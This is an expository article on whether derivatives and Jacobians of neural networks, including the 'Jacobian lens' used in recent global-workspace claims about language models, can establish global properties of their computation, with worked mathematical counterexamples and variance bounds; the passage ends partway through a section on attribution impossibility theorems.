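# Whether local sensitivity measurements reveal global properties of a neural network's computation

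## What local sensitivity is and what people infer from it

Local sensitivity is how much an output changes per unit of a very small change in something that feeds it, measured at one particular point. In a neural network, the output might be the score the network gives to a word, and the thing that changes might be the input text or an activation, the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one position in the text. This quantity is called the derivative, and the software that trains networks computes derivatives routinely. Researchers also use derivatives to study trained networks, often to infer a global property, which is something true of the network's behaviour or organisation over a whole range of inputs and over large changes. A derivative alone does not establish a global property, so the inference needs further evidence, and how much depends on the claim.

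The question became pressing in July 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates how a very small change in an activation would shift the words a model goes on to produce, averages the estimate over a thousand texts, and ranks the vocabulary accordingly. After a long series of experiments with the lens, the researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concluded that language models have something like a global workspace, a limited store whose contents are available to many processes at once. One theory in neuroscience holds that such a workspace underlies conscious access in people. The researchers did not claim that the models reproduce the brain's full architecture, and they took no position on subjective experience. By September, other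 researchers had applied the lens to Mamba models, which pass a running state from token to token (*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, 2026), and to networks that run the same layers several times (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026).

### The transformer in brief

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, usually several thousand numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. The running total is called the residual stream. *J-Space* (2026), a community article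 on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, draws it as a central wire with every block connected to it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Local sensitivity describes how a small change at one point in a network's computation changes the result at a later point. Suppose someone adds a small vector to the residual stream at a middle layer. The residual stream is a running sum, so the vector stays in it and can affect every later block at that position. Attention can also carry its effects to later positions, but never to earlier ones. By the final layer, the resulting change may point in a quite different direction from the vector that was added.

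### The derivative and the Jacobian, in numbers

A function with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the machinery. Let

$$y_1 = x_1 x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1^2 - x_2,$$

and start at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$, where the outputs are 6 and 7. The derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is the rate at which $y_1$ changes when $x_1$ moves very slightly and $x_2$ stays put. For this function it equals $x_2$, which here is 2. There are four such rates, one for each pairing of an output with an input. The Jacobian is the matrix that collects them, with a row for each output and a column for each input:

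$$J = \begin{pmatrix} x_2 & x_1 \\ 2x_1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 6 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A directional derivative measures how the outputs change when both inputs move together. Multiplying the Jacobian by the unit vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives $(3.6, 2.8)$, so $y_1$ rises at a rate of 3.6 and $y_2$ at a rate of 2.8 per unit of movement in that direction.

Those are rates at the starting point. Actual steps in the same direction give these results for $y_1$:

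| Length of step | Change the derivative predicts | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.3648 | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.08 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

For a smooth function, the error in a first-order approximation shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step size once the step is small enough. When the error is quadratic, a step ten times longer makes it a hundred times larger. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that first-order formulas for activation edits are valid only when the edits are small. How small they must be depends on the function and can't be determined from the Jacobian matrix $J$.

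The Jacobian also depends on the input at which it is computed. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = -2$, the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is $-2$, so a small increase in $x_1$, which raised $y_1$ at the earlier point, now lowers it. In a language model, everything else in the context plays the role of $x_2$.

For a transformer, the inputs are the several thousand entries of the residual stream at some layer, and the outputs are the same number of entries at the final layer. The Jacobian is then a square matrix with several thousand rows. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the first-order effect of a small change in the inputs on every vocabulary score, ignoring the rescaling step.

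### Sensitivity to inputs, activations and weights

The same calculation answers different questions depending on what moves.

Sensitivity to inputs shows which parts of the text the output responds to. Text comes in whole tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the derivative refers to a small change in the vector that represents the token. A related technique is easy to confuse with this one. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reconstructs a model's prediction at a given input almost exactly with a linear system, on models of up to 70 billion parameters. It uses a "detached" Jacobian, which treats certain nonlinear parts of the network as constants for that input. This matrix doesn't measure sensitivity, because those constants would change if the input did.

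Sensitivity to activations matters most below, because claims about what a model has "in mind" are claims about its internal state. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) defines it by replacing the residual-stream vector at one layer and position with an arbitrary vector $\mathbf{u}$ and letting the rest of the network run normally. The log-probability of the answer is then a function of $\mathbf{u}$, and the sensitivity is the slope of that function at the original vector, where the altered run is identical to the ordinary one.

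Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Training adjusts them using the sensitivity of the model's error to each weight. Changing an activation affects one run, while changing a weight can affect every run, but to first order one can translate between the two kinds of change. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) multiplies a small weight change by the derivative of an activation with respect to the weights to get the resulting shift in that activation. Averaging this shift over examples gives a vector that a researcher could try adding to the activation directly.

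### Probes, derivatives and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a label, such as whether the text is in Spanish. Its success shows only that the label is linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes this from the presence of the information, which may take a nonlinear form that a linear probe recovers poorly. A probe can also score well by memorising word identities. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how this problem led researchers to run control tasks with random labels. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work reporting that other accurate probes exploited the format of the task.

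Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe found. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes three single-digit numbers and outputs their sum. The three units in its middle layer hold the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the inputs 2, 5 and 1, the units hold 7, 8 and 1. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly on every input, but changing that unit from 7 to 700 leaves the output at 8.

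In this case the derivative is correct, since it is 0 for the unit that doesn't affect the output and 1 for the unit the output copies. Because the network is linear, those values hold for changes of any size. So a derivative carries causal information that a probe lacks. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, draws the same contrast between regression and the Jacobian lens in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A regression from a middle layer to the final one captures anything correlated with a concept, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian instead shows which outputs would become more likely if the concept were infinitesimally stronger.

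A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which can differ from what an input currently contributes or what a larger change would do. In the earlier example $y_1 = x_1 x_2$, at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 2, yet $x_1$ contributes nothing and removing it would change nothing. Similarly, the output can be highly sensitive to a direction even when the activation currently contains none of it. The derivative can also be 0 where a larger change would matter. For example, a common type of unit outputs its input when the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. At an input of −1 its derivative is 0, but raising the input by 3 takes the output from 0 to 2. A flat stretch like this, where small changes do nothing and a large one would do a lot, is called saturation.

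A finite intervention detects both. The researcher changes an activation by more than an infinitesimal amount during a run and observes the output. An ablation removes a component or direction. Elazar and colleagues, as described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used a probe to find a direction, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed. A swap replaces one concept's direction with another's and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the July paper, explains why a swap is needed by using the example of a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Claude had silently picked a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude named it. The Soccer direction could likewise have tracked Claude's choice without affecting its answer.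 When the researchers replaced the Soccer direction with an equally strong Rugby direction, Claude answered that it had been thinking of rugby.

Interventions can also fail, because a large enough edit can break the model. Nanda, reporting his own steering experiments, concedes that this is always hard to rule out. But the Jacobian lens gets its directions from average first-order effects, and *J-Space* points out that researchers still have to intervene to establish what a direction does on a particular prompt.

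### Five claims that people rest on a derivative

One prompt from the July paper makes the differences concrete. It asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answers 8, and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppose a researcher finds that a slight push along the "spider" direction at some middle layer raises the score of "8". Here are five things the researcher might go on to assert:

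1. This small change has this effect here, on this prompt, at this layer and position.
2. A large change has the effect that the derivative predicts.
3. The effect holds across inputs.
4. The model is ready to report this content: it would correctly say "spider" if someone asked which animal it had in mind, whether or not anyone does ask.
5. The whole computation has a certain organisation, for instance around a shared workspace in which "spider" is one of the current contents.

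The first claim is true if the calculation is correct. A researcher can check it by actually applying a very small push and comparing the runs with and without it.

Testing the second claim requires making interventions of increasing size and comparing their effects with the derivative's prediction until the two diverge. This gives the linear range, which is the size of change up to which the prediction stays within a stated error. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports such a check on 46 Jacobians from a transformer. The error stayed around 5% for perturbations smaller than a tenth the size of a reference vector. The test covered only the effect on the next layer, so the same error can't be assumed for a lens that runs from the middle of a large model to its end. A successful swap doesn't settle the claim either. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant"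 changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, which is good evidence that the representation matters but weaker evidence that the derivative correctly predicted the size of the effect.

Testing the third claim requires measuring sensitivity at other inputs, including dissimilar ones. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the Jacobians of a single layer across related prompts, such as prompts about dogs, and finds them well aligned. This doesn't show that the Jacobians for a prompt about dogs and a page of computer code would also align, since a derivative can change sign when the context changes, as it did in the two-input example. The second claim extends the first to larger changes and the third extends it to more inputs, so either can be true without the other. A researcher who says that a model relies on a concept in general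 usually needs both to be true.

The fourth claim requires a correct report, which measurements of word scores don't include. A push that makes "spider" more likely might work by making the model output the word out of context or write about spiders, and neither is a report on its own state. Readiness to report means that the model's answer about its own state is right because of that state. The evidence therefore has to include cases where the experimenter knows the state, asks the model about it, and compares the answer with those given when the state is absent.

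The fifth claim is about how the parts relate to one another, so showing that many representations each pass the earlier tests would not establish it. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), distinguish three possibilities that a reader of the July paper could easily confuse. Some representations might be available for report and reasoning. Those representations might also form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters it and what it affects. That stream might also have the structure of the global workspace in the neuroscientific theory, which includes specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast. The second possibility does not follow from the first, nor the third from the second. They found the evidence strong for the first and were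 not yet convinced of the second.

Their distinction also shows why the fourth claim does not imply the fifth. A model might be able to report many of its states, each by a separate route, without any common store. The fifth claim does not imply the fourth either. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, explain in the same collection that people can report what is in the workspace because the broadcast reaches the processors that produce speech. If a system's broadcast reached everything except those processors, the system would have a workspace but could not report what was in it.

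## Stating the global claim and what derivatives can prove about it

The claim "The model relies on the concept of a spider" is almost impossible to refute because it leaves open which answers depend on the concept, in which texts, and how much they would change without it. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to specify the outputs, the inputs and the size of change that it covers. The researcher also has to specify how far off a prediction may be, and on how many inputs.

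A testable version of the claim for the spider prompt could cover a stated collection of prompts that describe a spider without naming it and ask for a fact about it. The test would add the "spider" direction to the activation at a chosen layer and the last prompt position, in any amount up to a tenth of the activation's length. The claim would be that, on at least 95% of the prompts, the derivative predicts the change in the correct answer's score to within 20%. The particular numbers matter less than choosing them before the test. If the prediction failed on 60 of 200 prompts, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Its defender could narrow it to smaller additions or a smaller set of prompts, but the change would be visible to everyone.

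*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes what the Jacobian lens finds as the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". The lens calculation has definite outputs, inputs and a size of change, but they are narrower than the phrase suggests.

| | What the lens calculates | What "poised to verbalize" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Scores of single tokens, at the current and later positions | A correct answer when someone asks what the model has in mind |
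| Inputs | An average over a thousand prompts | The particular prompt the model is reading |
| Size of change | Infinitesimal | The presence or absence of a whole concept |

To make "poised" refutable, a researcher could fix the wording of a question, the number of tokens within which the model must produce the word, and the rank at which a word counts as present in the lens. If the cutoff were the top ten, a word that ranked there but that the model did not produce within the token limit would count against the claim.

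Feature attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output, also require explicit choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort these methods by five choices: the quantity to explain, the reference input, the path between the two inputs, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for what the scores must add up to. They argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Two researchers who make different choices can get different scores from the same model without either making a mistake.

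### What finitely many derivatives leave open

Suppose a researcher knows the value and slope of a smooth function $f$ at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, and nothing else about it. Consider the function

$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,x^2(x-1)^2(x-2)^2.$$

The added term is 0 at all three points, and because each factor is squared, its slope is 0 there too. So $f$ and $g$ agree on everything the researcher measured. But halfway between the first two points, the added term is $c \times 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 2.25$, which is about 14 when $c = 100$ and about −14 when $c = -100$. Increasing the magnitude of $c$ makes the difference between $f$ and $g$ there arbitrarily large.

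This holds for any finite number of measurements. With a thousand points, the added term has a thousand factors, each squared. In several dimensions, each squared factor becomes the squared distance to a sample point. If the researcher also measures second derivatives, cubing the factors in the one-dimensional example instead of squaring them hides the difference again.

It may well be true that nobody trains a network to behave like $g$, but an inference that relies on this assumes something about which functions training produces, and that assumption has to be stated and defended. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much depends on it. They start with a class of functions that the model might belong to. They keep the functions that match the model's output at the input of interest, and then only those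 that also match its gradient there (the vector of slopes, one for each input variable). They call the gradient informative if the second step makes the remaining class less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels.

If the class contains only linear functions, the gradient is as informative as possible, since one value and one gradient determine the whole function. If it contains every differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, the gradient is uninformative in the technical sense that it rules out some functions but doesn't reduce the variety of behaviour elsewhere. Given a function that fits some random labels, one can alter it in a tiny region around the input so that it has the required gradient and still fits the labels. Günther and colleagues prove the same result for polynomials of unlimited degree.

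Their most instructive case is a function that looks like a straight line from a distance. An example is

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x),$$

which never strays more than 0.01 from the line $y = x$. Its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$. At $x = 0$ that is 11, and at $x \approx 0.00314$ it is −9. Someone who measured the slope at the second point would conclude that the function falls steeply, when over any distance worth caring about it rises at a rate of 1. The measurement is exact, and the function is simple on a large scale, but the slope reflects only the wiggle.

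### Saturation and interaction

A derivative can also mislead when the function has no wiggles at all. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes the point with a network that has one input and one ReLU (the unit described earlier, which turns negative inputs into 0):

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output $f(x)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, though $f(0) = 0$ and $f(2) = 1$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses this to show that gradients violate a requirement it calls Sensitivity(a): when an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common adjustment, still gives an attribution of 0 at $x = 2$, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out for the same function.

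This is the saturation problem, and it could easily occur in a language model that gives one answer a high probability. If the representation of "spider" is already strong enough to push the probability of "8" close to 1, strengthening it slightly may barely change that probability, even though removing it would change the answer.

Interactions between inputs can also hide effects. The function $f(x, y) = xy$ has the gradient $(y, x)$, which is $(0, 0)$ at the origin. Unlike with the saturated unit, even large interventions from this point show no effect if the experimenter changes one input at a time. Moving $x$ from 0 to 100 while $y$ stays at 0 leaves the output at 0, and so does moving $y$ alone. Moving both to 1 raises the output to 1. A network that needs two pieces of information together before it can answer has roughly this form, so an experimenter who adds each piece separately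 will see no effect from either.

The mixed second derivative of $xy$, the rate at which the slope in $x$ changes as $y$ changes, equals 1 everywhere, so it detects the interaction between $x$ and $y$. But an activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million pairs to check, and second derivatives can still miss interactions among three or more entries. For example, the first and second derivatives of $xyz$ are all zero at the origin. Ruling out interactions among many components requires either joint interventions or a reason to think that high-order interactions are rare.

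### Local and global invertibility

A researcher might claim that a network loses no information between a middle layer and the last one, meaning that different states at the middle layer always lead to different final states. Suppose the Jacobian of the map between these layers is square and invertible at a point, so that no direction of small change gets squashed to zero. If the derivatives are continuous, the inverse function theorem guarantees that the map has an inverse near that point. Even if this holds at every point, the map as a whole may not have an inverse.

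In one dimension that's right. A continuous slope that is never 0 can't change sign, so the function either always rises or always falls and never takes the same value twice. In two dimensions it fails. Take

$$F(x, y) = (e^x\cos y,\; e^x\sin y), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} e^x\cos y & -e^x\sin y \\ e^x\sin y & e^x\cos y \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of $J$ is $e^{2x}(\cos^2 y + \sin^2 y) = e^{2x}$, which is positive everywhere, so the Jacobian is invertible at every point. Yet $F(0, 0)$ and $F(0, 2\pi)$ are both $(1, 0)$. As $y$ goes from 0 to $2\pi$ with $x$ held at 0, the output travels around a circle back to its starting point. The Jacobian's invertibility ensures that the output keeps moving along this path, but doesn't prevent it from returning to an earlier value.

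A conjecture from 1884 held that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant must have a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three variables, which he credited to a large language model.

### Bounds that hold over a distance

All of these counterexamples exploit some freedom in how the derivative behaves away from the point of measurement. Limiting that freedom makes real guarantees possible. The most useful one for judging a linear range comes from Taylor's theorem. If the second derivative of $f$ is at most $M$ in size everywhere between $a$ and $a + h$, then

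$$|f(a+h) - f(a) - f'(a)h| \le \frac{Mh^2}{2}.$$

In the two-input example from the introduction, moving a distance $h$ from $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ makes the output $y_1 = x_1x_2$ equal to $(3 + 0.6h)(2 + 0.8h) = 6 + 3.6h + 0.48h^2$. The second derivative along this line is 0.96, so the bound on the error is $0.48h^2$. For steps of 0.1, 1 and 5, the bound is 0.0048, 0.48 and 12, which are exactly the errors in the earlier table.

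Turning the inequality round gives a guaranteed linear range. To keep the error below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the predicted change, it is enough to have

$$|h| \le \frac{2\varepsilon\,|f'(a)|}{M}.$$

In the example, a tolerance of 10% gives $h \le 2 \times 0.1 \times 3.6 / 0.96 = 0.75$. Weak effects are hard to extrapolate because, for a given $M$, halving the slope halves the guaranteed range, and a slope of 0 gives a range of 0.

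$M$ is hard to find. A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so the bound doesn't apply to a step that crosses one. Rounding off the kink gives the unit a second derivative, but a large one. If the slope goes from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, the second derivative must be at least 100 somewhere in between. A large network can contain many such bends, so how far real models stay close to linear has to be measured.

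Günther and colleagues arrive at the same requirement. Bounding both the gradient's size and how fast it can change is enough to make it informative, but bounding its size alone isn't. They also propose explanations that include, along with the gradient, a certified radius $r$ and a number $\delta$ such that, between any two points within that radius, the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ times the distance between them. Within the radius, $\delta$ can replace $M$, and the error of a first-order prediction is at most $\delta h^2/2$. They prove that such explanations are informative even when nothing else is known about the function except a bound on the size of its gradient.

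A weaker assumption supports a cruder guarantee, the Lipschitz bound. If the derivative is at most $L$ in size everywhere between two points, the output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The bound can prove that a change has little effect. For example, if "8" leads the next-best answer by 3 logits and the derivative of that lead is never larger than 2 in size, no change shorter than 1.5 can put that answer ahead. The bound can't prove that a change has a large effect, since a function with a large $L$ may still be nearly flat over most of its domain.

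The usual way to get a guaranteed $L$ for a deep network is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change, then multiply the bounds. If each of 40 layers can magnify a change by at most 1.5, the whole network can magnify it by at most $1.5^{40}$, or about 11 million, which is a valid bound but so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

### The exact change along a path

Nobody needs a bound on the second derivative if they know the Jacobian at every point along a path. For a smooth function and a straight path from $a$ to $b$,

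$$f(b) - f(a) = \int_0^1 J\big(a + t(b-a)\big)\,(b-a)\,dt.$$

Each Jacobian on the path gives the effect of a tiny step from that point, and adding up these effects gives the exact change, however curved the function is. The saturated unit shows how this fixes the earlier failure. Between 0 and 2, its slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

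Under a stronger condition, the formula also proves the claim about invertibility. Suppose there is a constant $c < 1$ such that, everywhere on the straight line between any two states, the Jacobian minus the identity matrix maps each vector to one at most $c$ times as long. Integrating along that line shows that the outputs are at least $1 - c$ times as far apart as the states, so different states can't have the same output. The circular map violates this condition because its Jacobian at $(0, \pi)$ is minus the identity, and subtracting the identity from that gives a matrix that reverses every vector and doubles its length.

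Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, divides the path integral among the input features. Each feature's share is its change from a baseline to the input, multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the straight path between them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes it as one of a family of path methods and traces it to Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a method from economics for dividing joint costs.

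The choice of path changes how the total is divided among the inputs, but not the total itself. For $f = xy$ and a straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, each input gets a score of ½. If the path instead moves $x$ to 1 first and then $y$, the output stays at 0 while $x$ changes and rises to 1 while $y$ changes, so $x$ gets 0 and $y$ gets 1. Both divisions add up to the correct total, and nothing in the function is a reason to prefer either one.

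Kinks also cause problems for path methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* notes that networks with ReLU or max functions may lack the continuous gradient these methods require. Often this hardly matters, because a path that crosses a few kinks meets them only at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. But the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along the kink of $\max(x, y)$ for its whole length, and the gradient doesn't exist there. Software still returns a number, which depends on how it breaks ties.

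Running the network at $a$ and $b$ and subtracting the outputs is an easier way to find the size of the change than computing the integral. In practice, software approximates the integral by sampling the slope at a limited number of points on the path, and comparing the resulting total with the difference between the two outputs is an easy way to catch a bad approximation. A matching total doesn't show that the change is divided accurately among the features, because errors in different features can cancel.

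### The cost of covering a space

Derivatives at a few points may leave too much open, but taking them on a grid that covers the whole region is impractical in high dimensions. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 along a line of length 1 needs about 10 points. The same spacing in 10 dimensions needs about $10^{10}$ points, which would take ten seconds at a billion measurements per second. In 20 dimensions, it would take more than 3,000 years at the same rate. For an activation with 4,096 entries, the number of grid points has more than 4,000 digits.

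Even a complete grid proves nothing about the function between its points without a limit on how the function varies there, because the earlier construction shows that it can vary arbitrarily between them. In 10 dimensions, a grid with spacing 0.1 leaves some points about 0.16 from the nearest sample. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the Taylor bound caps the error at those points at about $0.0125M$.

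Covering the whole activation space is impossible, and it would also be wasteful because real activations don't fill the space evenly. It is more realistic to make a claim about an average over a stated distribution of inputs, work with a few directions, or ask a narrower question.

### What average derivatives prove about variance

For averages there is a remarkably clean result. Let the input $x$ be a standard normal variable, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the output, $\mathrm{Var}\,f$, is the average squared distance of the output from its own mean, so it measures how much the output varies over the whole range of inputs. For every sufficiently regular function,

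$$(\mathbb{E}f')^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}\,f \;\le\; \mathbb{E}(f'^2).$$

The left side is the square of the average slope, and the right side is the average of the squared slope. Ernst, Reinert and Swan (2019), in *First order covariance inequalities via Stein's method*, credit the result to Chernoff and give a short proof from Stein's identity, which relates the average slope to the covariance between the input and the output.

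Chernoff's own proof of the upper bound used Hermite polynomials, and they make it easy to see where both bounds come from. These are polynomials $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ of increasing degree which, once scaled to have an average square of 1, are uncorrelated with one another under the bell curve. Write $f$ as a sum of them with coefficients $c_0, c_1, c_2, \ldots$. The derivative of $h_k$ is $\sqrt{k}\,h_{k-1}$, and the three quantities become

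$$c_1^2, \qquad c_1^2 + c_2^2 + c_3^2 + \cdots, \qquad c_1^2 + 2c_2^2 + 3c_3^2 + \cdots.$$

The inequalities follow from this because the average slope depends only on the linear part of the function, while the average squared slope weights each part in proportion to its degree. All three quantities agree when the function is linear, and *Strengthened Chernoff-type variance bounds* (2011) restates the known result that the upper bound is exact only for linear functions.

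| Function | $(\mathbb{E}f')^2$ | $\mathrm{Var}\,f$ | $\mathbb{E}(f'^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| $0.01\sin(1000x)$ | about 0 | 0.00005 | 50 |

The slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which is negative as often as it is positive and averages 0. The average slope therefore does not detect the function's effect at all, although the output varies a good deal. The saturated unit's slope is 0 at $x = 2$, but most inputs lie below 1, and both averages come close to the true variance. The last function is the earlier wiggle without the line. Its slope is $10\cos(1000x)$, whose square averages 50, while the output stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so the upper bound is too large by a factor of a million.

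A large average slope proves that the output varies substantially over the distribution, and a small average squared slope proves that it doesn't. An average slope near 0 or a large average squared slope proves neither.

The distribution matters as much as the function. For other distributions the upper bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f \le C\,\mathbb{E}(f'^2),$$

where $C$, the Poincaré constant, depends only on the distribution. For a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ it is $\sigma^2$. For some distributions no finite $C$ exists. Suppose the inputs lie either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and never in between. A smooth function that equals −1 on the left group and 1 on the right group has slope 0 at every input that ever occurs, yet its variance is 1 if the groups are equally common. A model's activations might fall into separate groups like this, say for English prose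 and for computer code. Gradients taken inside each group would then reveal nothing about the difference between the groups.

### Sobol' indices and active subspaces

Engineers who study large simulations have worked with these inequalities for years, because they face a similar problem: a model with many inputs, and a need to know which ones matter overall. Their standard answer is the Sobol' index, which assigns shares of the output's variance to independent inputs. The first-order index of an input measures what it contributes on its own. The total index also includes every interaction that it takes part in:

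$$S_i^{\text{tot}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{all inputs except } x_i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\,f}.$$

This is the variance of the output when only $x_i$ varies, averaged over the settings of the other inputs and divided by the output's total variance.

Estimating these indices takes many runs. Sobol' and Kucherenko, in work published in 2009, used a cheaper quantity, the average squared partial derivative $\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2\big]$, known as a derivative-based global sensitivity measure. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (2012) sets out general links between the two. The main one follows directly from the variance bound: apply it to $x_i$ with the other inputs fixed, then average over them. The result is

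$$S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{C_i\,\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}\,f},$$

where $C_i$ is the Poincaré constant of $x_i$. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) recommends it for low-cost screening, since an input whose bound is tiny can safely be left out of a more expensive analysis.

The total indices and the average squared derivatives both show that the product $xy$ depends on its inputs, even though its derivatives at the origin are zero. If both inputs are independent standard normal variables, the output has variance 1. Knowing either input alone leaves the expected output at 0, so both first-order indices are 0. Both total indices are 1, because when either input is fixed, varying the other still produces, on average, the full variance. The average squared derivative with respect to $x$ is the average of $y^2$, which is also 1, so the bound holds with equality.

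Screening can rule inputs out, but a large $\nu$ does not show that an input matters. For $f(x, y) = 0.01\sin(1000x) + y$ with the same inputs, $\nu_x$ is 50 and $\nu_y$ is 1. Ranking the inputs by these numbers would put $x$ far ahead, though it accounts for about 0.005% of the variance. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) expands the function in a series suited to the input distribution, which gives lower bounds as well as upper ones. Other work is extending the inequalities to new settings, as in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026).

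An important influence on the output may lie along a combination of inputs, which indices for single inputs can't isolate. The method of active subspaces looks for such combinations. It averages the products of all pairs of partial derivatives into one matrix,

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\mathsf T}\big],$$

and finds the matrix's eigenvectors, which are directions in the input space, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \cdots$ that give the average squared slope along each. If someone keeps the first $r$ directions and predicts the output as well as possible from those alone, the average squared error is at most a constant times $\lambda_{r+1} + \cdots + \lambda_d$, the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. *Pre-integration via Active Subspaces* (2022) credits the bound to Constantine and colleagues, and notes that the constant is 1 for standard normal inputs. *A function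 approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces* (2025) uses a bound of this kind in place of the true error, which is harder to minimise.

For $f = (x + y)^2$ with standard normal inputs, the eigenvalues are 16 and 0. The discarded eigenvalue is 0, which proves that the output depends on $x + y$ alone. For $f = xy$, both eigenvalues are 1. The bound on the error from dropping either direction is 1, which equals the variance of $f$, so it is uninformative.

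This is probably the closest that derivatives come to proving a claim about how a computation is organised, in this case that a high-dimensional computation depends mainly on a few directions. The proof requires a suitable input distribution, however. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2019) considers cases in which the Poincaré constants are unbounded and the usual error bound fails. It derives a replacement that shrinks more slowly as the discarded eigenvalues get smaller.

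The Jacobian lens averages the Jacobians themselves, so opposite slopes cancel, as they do for $x^2$. The active subspace method averages products of derivatives, so slopes of 2 and −2 both count as 4. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians in it. They also prove that a direction the averaging selects may account for almost none of the variance of the activations, or for almost all of it. This is possible because a derivative measures the response to a change of fixed size, regardless of how much the model's activations actually vary. In $f = 10x + y$, the output is ten times as sensitive to $x$ as to $y$. But if $x$ has a standard deviation of 0.01 and $y$ one of 10, nearly all the variation in both the inputs and the output comes from $y$.

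### An impossibility theorem and a way around it

Many attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, which is meant to overcome the limits of a single gradient. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large group of these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Two popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over different subsets of the other features.

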